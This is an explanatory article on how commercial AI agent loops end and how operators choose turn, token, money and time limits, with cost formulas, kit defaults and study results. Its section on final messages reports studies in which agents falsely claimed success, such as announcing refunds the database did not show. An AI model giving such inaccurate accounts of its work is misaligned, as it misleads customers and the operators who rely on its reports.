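# Step limits and stopping rules for commercial AI agents

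## How an agent loop runs and how it ends

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a web search, a file editor or a customer database, to carry out a task. A run is one execution of that loop, from when somebody gives the task until the loop ends. Usually the model ends the run itself by writing an answer. That answer can come too early, too late or never, so the people who build and use agents add other conditions. A step ceiling is a fixed limit on the number of passes through the loop or actions within it. A budget is a limit on the tokens, money or time that a run may use. A termination criterion is any condition that ends a run, including the model's own decision. These criteria are mostly chosen by the operator, the person or organisation that configures an agent and puts it to work. The choice matters because every pass costs money, and many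 passes change something outside the software, such as a file, a booking or a refund.

### The loop, step by step

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's programming agent, defines tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. One token often stands for a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model can handle only so many tokens in a single request, counting both what it reads and what it writes, and this limit is called its context window.

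The model can act only through other software. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and other software carries out the request. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model its input, executes the tools, adds the results to the conversation and enforces any limits.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the cycle in the guide to its agent development kit with a small programming job, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts":

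1. The model asks for a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read two files, the code and its tests. The harness returns their contents.
3. The model asks for an edit to the code and then for another run of the tests. This time all three pass.
4. The model writes a short text reporting the fix and asks for no tool. The loop ends.

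Each of these is a turn, meaning one model response plus the execution of any tool calls it contains. The job takes four turns but five tool calls, since the middle two turns contain two calls each. A limit of four would let the job finish if it counted turns, but would stop it just before the last test run if it counted tool calls. Job lengths vary widely. Anthropic's guide puts a question such as "what files are here?" at two or three turns, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

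Vendors (the companies that supply models, development kits or finished agents) define a turn differently. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the agent's answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its development kit, likewise calls a whole run one "application-level turn". But the kit's setting for maximum turns limits the passes inside a run. A limit of 50 turns may therefore mean quite different things in different products.

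An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. In Anthropic's kit, the subagent returns only its final response. This adds a summary to the main agent's history instead of the full record of the subagent's work, but the subagent's turns still cost money.

### Why later turns cost more

The model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* calls the interface stateless, so every request must include the full conversation history. By the fourth turn of the test-fixing job, the input includes the original prompt, the tool definitions, the test output, both files and the edit. If the first request has 5,000 input tokens and every turn adds 2,000, the twentieth request has 43,000.

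Bolin concedes that the total data sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. With prompt caching, the vendor charges less for input tokens that repeat the start of an earlier request and does not have to repeat the computation for them. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows linearly. However, the match must be exact, and changing the available tools or the model mid-conversation can break it. OpenAI also offers to store the history on its servers, so the operator's software sends only what is new. This reduces network traffic, which Bolin says is generally the smaller expense.

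A long enough run fills the context window. Many harnesses then replace the older history with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive it. If an operator writes "give up after ten attempts" only in the opening prompt, that instruction may be gone by the tenth attempt. Compaction does not affect a limit that the harness enforces.

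### Five ways a run can end

Development kits have long lists of status codes for the end of a run, but the endings fall into five kinds.

1. The model stops asking for tools and writes a final message. This is the natural ending.
2. A check outside the agent passes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a command in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with which a user sets a goal such as a score of 90 for a web page. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate evaluator model tests the condition and sends the agent back to work if the page falls short.
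3. The harness detects a stall, for example an agent that repeats the same failing action.
4. The run reaches a limit on turns, tokens, money or time.
5. A person or an error interrupts. The user presses a stop button, a safety filter blocks the response, or the process crashes.

Unlike the other cases, stalls have no entry in the lists of stop reasons from Anthropic and Strands Agents, an open-source agent development kit. But both kits provide hooks, which are points in the loop where operators can attach their own code, including a stall check.

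A failed tool call does not normally end the loop. Strands Agents passes the error back to the model so that it can try another way, and Anthropic's kit does the same when a permission rule blocks a call. This is sensible, but it means an agent can keep trying when a tool is permanently broken. A request for human approval pauses the run, and OpenAI advises operators to resume the same run afterwards instead of starting a new one.

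### A final message is weak evidence of a finished task

OpenAI and Anthropic define the natural ending in nearly the same way. In the Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents*, an output is final if it is text of the desired type and includes no tool calls. In Anthropic's version, the harness continues while the model's stop reason, the field that records why the model stopped generating, is "tool_use", and exits on any other value. Both rules depend on the form of the response rather than on whether the task is complete.

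The gap exists even when the model is honest and competent. Bolin notes that the last message may be a follow-up question to the user. In Anthropic's rule, "anything else" includes refusals and responses cut off mid-sentence by the token limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* adds that the model sometimes returns an empty response marked as a normal end, particularly after tool results. The same page tells developers to check the stop reason every time, but its shortest sample loop returns any response other than a tool request as the final one. A developer who copies that sample without adding a check will pass on truncated answers as complete.

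Some runs end normally but with a false report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, in which a program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. The agent failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those its closing message claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that the database did not show. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, but Advani cautions that one such domain cannot establish the cause. The 616 cases were about 6% of all runs, so a claim of success was still usually true. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers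 agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Those models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones seem better but still unreliable. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots and must declare whether they succeeded. Three configurations made 75 attempts each and wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. The Astra configuration ended with a correct assessment more often, including when it had failed.

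A model can also stop early without claiming anything false. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. An agent can also carry on after the work is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that navigate and act in a physical setting, found that InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to report reaching the goal in only 4 episodes, so the problem lies at least partly in the model and not in the loop. Limits help with an agent that overruns but not with one that quits early, which only an outside check would send back to work.

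### Who sets the limits

Several parties can limit the same run, often without knowing of each other.

- The model vendor fixes the context window. It may also run a loop on its own servers: when a Claude model uses Anthropic's web search, the vendor's loop stops by default after 10 iterations for each request and hands back an unfinished, paused response.
- The author of the development kit decides which limits exist at all and what happens if nobody sets them. In Anthropic's kit, an agent without limits runs until the model finishes.
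- The vendor of a finished agent product can build in ceilings of its own.
- The operator sets values for a particular deployment, such as a maximum of 30 turns or two dollars.
- The user can add "stop after 5 tries" to the request, or cancel.

Each of these limits counts its own unit over its own stretch of work, and the first one the run reaches takes effect. When one limit is nested inside another, the outer number can be misleading. Anthropic's sample code for resuming paused web searches allows five requests, each of which can include ten iterations on Anthropic's servers, so a loop capped at five requests can run fifty iterations.

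The period a limit covers matters as much as its size. Strands Agents resets its counters at every invocation, so a limit of 20 turns allows up to 40 across two user messages. Anthropic's kit also resets the turn count when a queued message begins a new turn, but it counts spending, including by subagents, against the money budget across the whole conversation. In that kit, the money budget is therefore more useful than the turn limit for bounding a whole conversation. When a run reaches several limits at once, Strands Agents reports only one, giving priority to turns, then total tokens, then output tokens. Runs logged as reaching the turn limit may therefore have used up their tokens too.

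### Two opposite errors

Any limit can stop a run that would have succeeded. In Anthropic's test-fixing example, a maximum of two turns ends the run after the agent has read the files but before it edits anything, so the operator pays for the diagnosis without getting a repair. With a maximum of three, the agent makes the edit and the tests pass, but it has no turn left for its closing message, so the kit reports an error even though the job is done. Anthropic therefore tells operators to count the turns with tool calls and add one.

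The opposite error is to continue a run that will not succeed. Anthropic says that running an agent without limits is fine for well-scoped tasks, but that open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase" can lead to long runs. That request has no clear point of completion. An agent can also have a clear goal but no way to reach it, for example because a password it needs has expired. Because the history grows with every turn, the last and least useful turns tend to cost the most.

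A higher limit cuts off fewer runs that would have succeeded but wastes more money on runs that would not, and a lower limit does the reverse. No limit prevents both errors, because the number of turns doesn't measure progress. At turn 30, an agent one edit away from success and an agent going in circles have used the same number of turns. The operator can see the waste on the bill, but a run that would have succeeded two turns later leaves only a limit error, just as a hopeless run does. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the cut-off hides how long the run would have lasted and how it would have turned out. *CodeActionBench* makes a similar point about the agent's own verdict, which is unobserved if a budget ends the attempt before the agent claims success or failure, and so should not be counted as a wrong answer.

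## Choosing whether to limit turns, tokens, money or time

In one run, a limit of 30 turns might take effect at the same point as a limit of two million tokens, five dollars or ten minutes, but a run with larger files or slower tools would reach those four limits at very different points. The operator therefore has to choose a unit based on what could go wrong, such as an endless loop, a large bill, too many refunds or a customer who waits too long. The development kit narrows the choice, because kits offer different limits and count them differently.

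### What each unit bounds and misses

A turn limit caps how many times the model can respond. It needs no price list, doesn't depend on how busy the servers are, and stops any agent that keeps repeating itself. But turns vary in size, since an agent may read a single line in one turn and a 30,000-token log in another. Anthropic's kit also has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons, so 30 turns at high effort generally use more tokens than 30 at low effort. Turn limits suit routine work with similar runs and are a reasonable backstop elsewhere.

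Turn limits are a poor way to restrict what an agent does. Anthropic's kit can run read-only tools at the same time, and it runs tools that change something one after another, but all the calls in one response belong to the same turn. An agent limited to ten turns could make five refunds in each of the first nine, 45 in total, and use the last to report them. An operator who wants at most three refunds has to count refund calls. Some interfaces have a built-in limit on calls to a particular tool. The sample code in Anthropic's *Server tools*, a guide to the tools that the company runs on its own servers, allows at most ten web searches and five page fetches. Counting calls can still miss actions, since a single command can start a script that edits a thousand files.

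A token budget measures how much the model processes, so it accounts for long responses and large files, which a turn limit does not. It suits operators who run a model on their own hardware without per-token charges, and those with a fixed token quota from a vendor. Operators can easily misjudge the total because every request sends the history again, and those tokens count again. The budget also counts all tokens equally, although vendors typically charge several times more for output than for input, and much less for cached input. Strands Agents lets operators limit output tokens separately, but this hardly restrains an agent that reads a lot and writes little.

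A money budget combines all of these token types, and the prices of different models, into the amount that appears on the bill. Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production. It suits runs that use subagents and open-ended work where the number of turns isn't known beforehand. However, Anthropic's kit calculates the cost of each response from the token usage that the model interface returns, so the total leaves out money that a tool spends on renting a server, buying a plane ticket or paying a refund. A small budget also does little to prevent damage, since an agent can delete a database with a few cents' worth of tokens.

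A time limit caps how long someone waits. It suits a chat with a customer, or a nightly job that has to finish before the office opens. It does little to control cost, because ten subagents working in parallel can spend ten times as much per minute as one. It also makes results less repeatable, because an agent that finishes well within the limit one day may run out of time the next if a website responds slowly.

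If the harness checks the time limit only before each model call, it cannot interrupt a tool that hangs, so the operator needs a separate timeout for tools. OpenAI's kit has one for function tools. Operators should also decide whether time spent waiting for human approval counts toward the limit. If it does, an agent with a ten-minute limit will run out of time while waiting overnight for approval.

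### What a run of a given length costs

The cost of a run depends on the history, which each request repeats. Let P be the number of input tokens in the first request, which contains the instructions, tool definitions and task. Let a be the number of tokens each turn adds to the history, including the model's response and the tool results. Let o be the number of tokens the model writes per turn, and T the number of turns.

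Turn 1 has P input tokens, turn 2 has P + a, turn 3 has P + 2a, and turn T has P + a(T − 1). In the sum of all turns, P appears T times. The growth a appears 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) times, which equals T(T − 1)/2. Therefore:

- Input tokens = TP + aT(T − 1)/2
- Output tokens = oT

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt, its context grows by 1,500 tokens per turn, and it produces 300 output tokens per turn. Illustrative prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A run of 50 turns uses 500,000 input tokens for the prompt and 1,837,500 for the added context, which together cost $7.01. Its 15,000 output tokens cost $0.23, for a total of about $7.24. A run of 100 turns costs about $25.73, so doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 3.6.

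Prompt caching changes the result a lot, because only tokens that are new to the conversation then cost the full price. These are the P tokens of the first request and the a tokens that each later turn adds, or P + a(T − 1) in total. If all other input costs a tenth of the normal price, 50 turns cost about $1.15 and 100 turns about $3.41, so doubling the turns roughly triples the cost. With caching, the hundredth turn costs about 1.6 times as much as the first, compared with about 14 times without it.

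The formula assumes that every turn adds the same number of tokens, that the harness never replaces the history with a summary, and that the cache never expires. It also leaves out any surcharge for storing tokens in the cache. All of these assumptions fail at some point in real runs, so the formula is better for comparing limits than for predicting a bill.

The example shows that limits in different units can stop a run at very different points. A budget of five dollars covers 40 turns without caching and 125 with it. A limit of 500,000 total tokens covers only 20 turns, although the last request contains just 38,500 input tokens. If the agent reads larger files, so that a is 6,000 instead of 1,500, a 50-turn run without caching costs almost 24 dollars instead of seven, and a limit on turns alone would not prevent that increase.

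### How well turns predict cost in recorded runs

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined how turns relate to cost in 600 published runs of programming agents. The sample had 150 runs for each combination of two harnesses (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Minimax-M2.5). The published records contained the conversations but no token counts or bills, so Kumar counted the tokens and simulated a cache that matches all repeated input.

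The number of turns alone explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool result alone explained 4%. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. Cost rose more slowly than in the worked example, probably because the example keeps the growth per turn fixed. In Kumar's sample, longer runs tended to have smaller tool results. The tenth of runs with the fewest turns had a median of 36 turns and a median result of 655 tokens. The tenth with the most turns had a median of 168 turns and a median result of 334 tokens, and its median cost was seven times as high.

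The 84% figure is less informative than it sounds because, as Kumar acknowledges, the relation is partly mechanical. Cost is a sum over turns, so longer runs cost more almost by definition. But cost also grew faster than the number of turns, and runs with larger tool results did not tend to be more expensive, neither of which follows from the definition. Kumar does not claim that agents could finish the same tasks in fewer turns.

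The selection of runs is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a limit. The published collection excludes runs that reached the maximum number of iterations or that the harness ended early, which are the runs a limit affects. An agent that rereads a huge log until its turns run out would be missing from the data, so large tool results may matter more in runaway runs than Kumar's 4% suggests. Both models are open-weight and all the tasks are programming tasks, so a proprietary model that answers customers could behave differently. Kumar also used one tokenizer for both models, so the absolute token counts may be off by 10 to 20%.

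Despite these caveats, the study supports using turns as a rough substitute for money when the tasks are similar. The cost per turn was fairly stable across the sample, with a standard deviation of 28% of the mean. Reusing a turn limit for a different kind of work would be less safe.

In the study's simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and a calculation from list prices that ignored this overstated the cost by a factor of about 7.1 on average. The factor depends on near-perfect caching, falling to 4.0 at 90% cache efficiency and to 1.45 at 50%. The worked example gives similar ratios, 6.3 for 50 turns and 7.6 for 100. With good caching, an operator who used list prices to set a budget of $25.73 for 100 turns would allow more than 300.

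Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a run can increase the total cost, because the new model has no cached copy of the history and must read all of it at its full input price. Kumar shows that the switch saves money only if that price is below the stronger model's price for cached input. For example, switching to a model at 20% of the stronger model's list price loses money if the stronger model's cached input is priced at 10% of that list price.

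An operator can also lower the growth per turn by capping the size of a single tool result. SWE-agent does this by default at 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens. In Kumar's sample, the harness cut off fewer than 1% of results, because the median result had only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the combination of model and harness. The harness's message at the cut seems to matter. When it included advice, such as searching for a narrower pattern, the agent's next action narrowed the request in 77% of cases. When it only noted that text was missing, the share was 44%, though there were just 50 such cases.

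### Defaults in nine kits and interfaces

If the operator sets no limit, the default determines how long a run can last. The table covers eight development kits and one model interface. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of connected steps. The other kits not mentioned earlier are Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), Vercel's AI SDK, Pydantic AI and CrewAI. Rows marked 2025 describe releases from that year. Later releases may differ, so operators should check these values against their installed version.

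| Kit or interface | Unit counted | Default | When the software checks | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 (2025) | Before each model call | An agent that takes over the conversation shares the count; an agent that serves as a tool has its own run |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns; dollars | No limit on either | Turns as each one ends; dollars after each model response | Their spending counts towards the budget |
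| Claude server-side tools | Passes through the loop on Anthropic's servers | 10 per request, more in batches | During the request, which then pauses | Each request has its own count |
| LangGraph | Super-steps (rounds of graph execution) | 25 in JavaScript | After each super-step | Unclear for a graph inside another graph |
| Strands Agents | Turns; total tokens; output tokens | No limit (2025) | Within each invocation, starting from zero | Each invocation has its own count |
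| Google ADK | Model calls | 500 (2025) | Before each model call | Subagents in the same invocation share the count |
| Vercel AI SDK | Steps (a model response with its tool calls) | 1 for a plain generation call, 20 for the agent class (2025) | After each step with tool results | An agent that serves as a tool has its own count |
| Pydantic AI | Model requests | 50 (2025) | Before each request | They share the count only if the operator passes the usage record on |
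| CrewAI | Iterations | 20 (2025) | Before each iteration | Each agent has its own count |

These defaults range from a single step to no limit at all, so moving an agent from one kit to another can change its behaviour even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same. An agent limited to one step can request a tool call but stops before it can use the result, while the same agent with no limit can run overnight.

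In JavaScript, LangGraph still stops at 25 super-steps per run by default, according to LangChain's documentation from November 2026 and *Config*, its reference entry for the JavaScript client. For Python, the evidence is older and less consistent. In the forum thread *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 reported an agent that stopped at 25. A reply in another thread, *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*, quotes a line of the Python source code that sets the limit to 25 unless an environment variable overrides it. But the release notes for version 1.2.14 of LangChain's Python package list an update to the limit for agents built with its create_agent function, without giving the new value. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for Python users, mentions a default but no number. It is safer for Python operators to set the limit themselves than to rely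 on 25.

Vendors say little about why they chose their numbers, and the documentation discussed here gives no evidence of how long useful work takes. LangChain comes closest to an explanation. Its reference entry *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* covers a setting that rejects any limit below 25, and LangChain explains that a lower value would break otherwise valid runs. That does not show that 25 is enough. According to the help page, complex graphs may reach the default naturally, and the page's sample code raises the limit to 1,000. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* states that the error is meant to prevent infinite loops, which a limit of 25, 100 or 1,000 would do. OpenAI's guide explains how its turn limit works without arguing for a value, and Anthropic recommends a budget without suggesting an amount.

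### Counting rules that change what a number means

LangGraph's limit counts super-steps, which are neither turns nor tool calls, so it is hard to translate into an amount of work. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls but finished under a limit of 50. Another forum member, who had read the source code, explained that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tools run in parallel. Seventeen model calls with 16 rounds of tools between them therefore come to about 33 to 35 super-steps.

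By this rule, a simple agent uses about two super-steps per model call, so the default of 25 allows only 12 model calls. LangChain lets operators attach their own functions before or after each model call, and many of these run as separate nodes of the graph. With one such function before every model call, each call uses three super-steps and the default allows only eight calls. Adding even a logging function this way could therefore cause runs to fail.

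This account comes from a forum, not from LangChain's documentation, and its numbers are slightly inconsistent. The answer's formula allows at most 16 model calls under a limit of 50 with the add-ons it attributes to nirgi's agent, but the run completed 17. The explanation is still a useful approximation, and the advice that follows from it is also useful. The answer recommends limiting model calls and tool calls with LangChain's separate settings for each, and keeping the super-step limit well above them to catch runaway loops. Its suggested configuration has limits of 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 super-steps.

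Nested graphs also make the step count uncertain. *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?*, a question on the same forum, describes a graph with three nodes, one of which runs another three-node graph. The run uses six super-steps if LangGraph adds up both levels, but three if it counts only the outer graph. An operator who builds subagents this way should test which rule applies before relying on the limit.

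Counting requests is a poor substitute for counting turns when an agent uses Anthropic's server-side tools. In one response, a Claude model can call a tool that fetches a web page on Anthropic's servers and another that runs a command on the operator's computer. Anthropic returns that response before fetching the page so that the operator's harness can run the command first. The page arrives with the next request, so one group of parallel calls spans two requests. The server-side loop also pauses when it reaches its own limit, and it can pause again after being continued, so Anthropic advises operators to cap continuations. The server-side limit is higher in batch processing, so a task that pauses in normal use may finish in a single request in a batch.

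An agent can take more turns in total than its turn limit if users send messages while it is still working, because Anthropic's kit restarts the turn count for each queued message. With a limit of 30, an initial request and three queued messages can use 120 turns. The kit does not restart the money total for queued messages. Once spending reaches the budget, later messages in the conversation end with a budget error until a command clears the conversation and resets the budget.

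The definition of a turn can also change within one kit. In March 2026, Anthropic described a turn as a round trip in which the model calls tools and receives the results, and said the turn limit counted only these turns. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* still had this wording in September. By November, Anthropic had redefined a turn as any pass through the loop and told operators to allow one extra turn for the final message. Its estimate for the question "what files are here?" therefore rose from one or two turns to two or three.

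It is unclear from the revised text whether Anthropic changed the software or only corrected the description. Both versions include the same example, in which a limit of two stops the test-fixing job before the edit, as it would under either rule. The rules differ at a limit of three, which allowed the closing message only under the old wording. An operator who chose a tight limit based on the earlier text should raise it by one. Anyone comparing turn counts from different months should first check that the counts include the same things.

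### Why spending can exceed a money budget

A money budget in Anthropic's kit is a threshold for stopping, not a guaranteed maximum. The kit can calculate a response's cost only when the response arrives with its token usage, and it then compares the total with the budget. The response that reaches the budget therefore still completes and costs money. In the worked example without caching, 40 turns cost $4.89, so an agent with a $5 budget continues. The run ends after the next response, which brings the total to $5.10.

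The excess tends to be larger late in a long run, because each request includes more history. The hundredth turn in the example costs 48 cents without caching. A long response can add more at any point. At 15 dollars per million output tokens, writing a 60,000-token file costs 90 cents.

Subagents can add to the overshoot. Once total spending reaches the budget, the kit refuses to start new subagents and stops those running in the background, but they can spend more before they stop. If three subagents each add 30 cents in that time, the run with a five-dollar budget ends at about six dollars. This enforcement requires Claude Code version 2.1.217 or later. Anthropic advises operators to leave headroom when they set the budget. A run that must not cost more than six dollars needs a budget below that amount, and the necessary margin grows with the number of subagents that can work at once.

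The operator's records can leave out part of the excess. The kit's main usage field covers only the main agent's loop, while a separate field with usage by model also covers the subagents. After a crash, the cost fields in the final result may be zero even though the run cost money. An operator adding up these results to check whether the budget works should use the field that includes subagents and look up the cost of crashed runs separately.

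## Setting the number from records of past runs

An operator can run the agent on a sample of real tasks and note the turn at which each successful run ended, rather than rely on a kit's default.

### The procedure in six steps

1. Define success without relying on the agent's closing message, since Advani found that many failed runs ended with a claim of success. For a programming agent, success can mean that a set of tests passes. For a customer service agent, it can mean that the database contains the right booking. The operator should also put a rough value in money on a success, because the best ceiling depends on it.

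2. Run a representative sample under a loose limit. The sample needs the same mix of tasks as real use, including some that turn out to be impossible, and it should keep the users' own wording. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave the model Kimi K3 the same five programming tasks with more or less detailed descriptions. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the number of turns by about 16% and the cost by about 30%. A ceiling that comes from tidy descriptions will therefore be too low for users who write one line.

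3. Plot the share of tasks solved by each turn. For turn 20, this is the number of runs that ended successfully at or before turn 20, divided by all runs in the sample, including the failures. The average cost under the same limit belongs next to it. SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a widely used set of programming tasks, made such a plot from runs with a limit of 250 steps and three dollars. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until around 100.

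4. Choose a ceiling. One simple method is to take the longest successful run and add a margin. Vals AI, a company that tests models, arrived at 150 steps in this way, starting from the highest number of steps that solved any of 42 tasks rated at one to four hours of work. This protects nearly all successes, which makes sense in a test that compares models. It is expensive for a business, because agents spend most of their money on tasks they cannot solve, as SWE-bench (2025) points out in another post. An operator who pays the bill should weigh the extra successes against the extra cost.

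5. Test the ceiling on fresh tasks, since a number that fits one sample well may fit the next one badly. A limit that the agent doesn't know about changes nothing before the run reaches it. The operator can therefore record unrestricted runs on the fresh tasks and work out what the limit would have done to them. A countdown that the agent can see does change its behaviour, so testing it takes new runs, and many more of them.

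6. Repeat the measurement when the model or the mix of tasks changes.

The difference in step 5 is large. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with two runs per task, detecting a change of two percentage points in the solve rate takes 56 tasks when the paper's stopping rule is applied to recorded runs, and 1,184 when two separate sets of runs are compared. A tight ceiling would need more than 56 because it changes the outcome of more runs, but using the same recordings would still take fewer tasks than comparing separate sets of runs.

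The plot in step 3 shows when agents submitted their work, which can be much later than when they solved the task. In *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct version of the code. The submission turn is the right one to plot if the harness discards unsubmitted work at the limit. If the harness keeps that work, the limit loses fewer successes than the plot suggests.

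### Runs that the limit cuts off

The sample needs a loose limit because a run that reaches the limit is censored. In Smékal's study, the original limit of 60 turns cut off 112 of the 2,700 runs, about 4%, even though the five tasks had median lengths of only 12 to 38 turns. Smékal reran those 112 with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 of them completed.

The second attempts started from the beginning, and the model's output varies between attempts, so some of the 108 may have needed fewer than 60 turns the second time. The result does not prove that 108 of the original runs would have finished if allowed to continue, but it makes it very unlikely that most of them were hopeless.

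The 60-turn limit also cut off more of the runs with sparse task descriptions, because sparse descriptions led to longer runs. If Smékal had left out the runs that were cut off, sparse descriptions would have seemed to need fewer turns than they do. Counting those runs as failures would have made sparse descriptions look less successful than they are.

Suppose an operator records 100 runs with a limit of 30 turns. Sixty succeed, 25 end by themselves without success, and the limit cuts off the other 15. A plot of the share solved by each turn is correct up to turn 30, where it reaches 60%. With a higher limit, the final figure could be anything from 60 to 75%. Leaving out the 15 cut-off runs gives 60 out of 85, or 71%, but this assumes they would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. The limit also affects percentiles of run length. Since only 85 runs ended by themselves, the operator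 knows the 75th percentile but not the 90th.

The best remedy is to run the censored tasks again with a higher limit. That isn't always possible with records from real use, where the limit may have changed several times. The operator can still estimate the chance of success at each turn by dividing the number of runs that succeeded on that turn by the number that started it. A run stopped by a limit of 30 counts for turns 1 to 30 and is left out after that. Medical researchers handle patients who leave a trial early in much the same way. The method assumes that tasks with low limits were about as hard as the others. If the operator gave the hardest tasks the highest limits, the estimates for late turns will apply only to hard tasks.

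### Why old numbers expire

In 2022, ReAct, an early method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, had a limit of 7 steps for answering a question and 5 for checking a fact. In 2024, the SWE-agent harness with GPT-4 took a median of 12 steps on the programming tasks it solved, not counting runs that used up their budget. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) reports that by 2025, five leading agents had medians of 41 to 58 turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. Some of those tasks took more than 175 turns.

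These figures are not directly comparable, because ReAct's numbers are limits while the others are observed lengths, and repairing software takes more steps than answering a question. But operators also see tasks and models change together, because they tend to give harder tasks to better models. A limit of 25 turns would have seemed ample for the SWE-agent of 2024 but would have stopped most runs of the leading agents a year later.

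A newer model does not always need more turns. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven recent models on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, and the models' median run lengths differed by a factor of five. The steps in the table are model turns.

| Model | Score | Median steps | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 33 | 26–44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 73 | 55–93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 127 | 94–166 |
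| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 137 | 103–178 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 160 | 114–199 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 160 | 128–205 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 166 | 127–217 |

A ceiling of 44 steps would let three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra runs finish, but it would cut off more than three quarters of the runs with any of the other six models. A ceiling of 205 steps, which suits Claude Opus 5.5, would be too high after a switch to Astra, because an agent stuck in a loop could continue for more than four times as long as a normal Astra run.

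The right limit also depends on the kind of work. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents that wrote and repaired robot programs in Claude Code took medians of 31 to 47 turns, with a cap of 80. That cap would be far too low for most of the models in the table if they were repairing unfamiliar code.

Collecting a full sample of runs for a new task takes time, but a single run can give a first estimate of the task's cost. Smékal used the costs of four tasks to predict the cost of an unseen one, across different task descriptions and levels of reasoning effort. The median error was 161%, and it fell to 36% after one 11-cent trial run on the new task. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the true average cost in 90% of the settings. Individual runs vary around that average, so a budget for a single run needs a larger margin.

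### Caps at three percentiles, with a countdown

Gao and Peng of ByteDance ran the most direct test of turn limits. They ran an agent with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, first without a limit and then with turns capped at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's unrestricted runs. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these caps were 44, 52 and about 64 turns. GPT 4.1 had similar caps, while those for Gemini 2.5 Pro were much lower, at 19, about 28 and about 44. After every tool result, a reminder told the agent how many turns it had left. An agent that produced no patch (a change to the code) could try again, up to three attempts in total.

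In two further conditions, the agent started with a lower cap and received a single extension to the next higher cap if it ran out of turns. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost for all 100 tasks.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
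| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |

The lowest cap hurt results badly, especially for Gemini, which produced no patch for 63 of the 100 tasks. With the cap at the 75th percentile, Claude lost four points and GPT lost five, while Gemini gained two. Costs fell by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT and 68% for Gemini. Gao and Peng call this cap a "sweet spot" and recommend it to operators with tight budgets.

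The best cap depends on how much a solved task is worth. With Claude, raising the cap from the 50th to the 75th percentile solved eight more tasks for $63, or about $8 each. Removing the cap solved another four for $138, or about $35 each, which is worthwhile for an operator who values a solved task at $50 but not for one who values it at $20. With GPT, removing the 75th-percentile cap cost about $25 per additional solved task. These figures are rough, because a difference of four or five tasks in a single round of 100 may be due to chance.

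Other models are unlikely to match Gemini's 68% saving. Its total turns fell by only 28%, so the cap mostly removed very expensive late turns. Google charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, and the reported bill is high enough that some of Gemini's prompts must have exceeded that size. Gao and Peng also switched off prompt caching, which made late turns more expensive.

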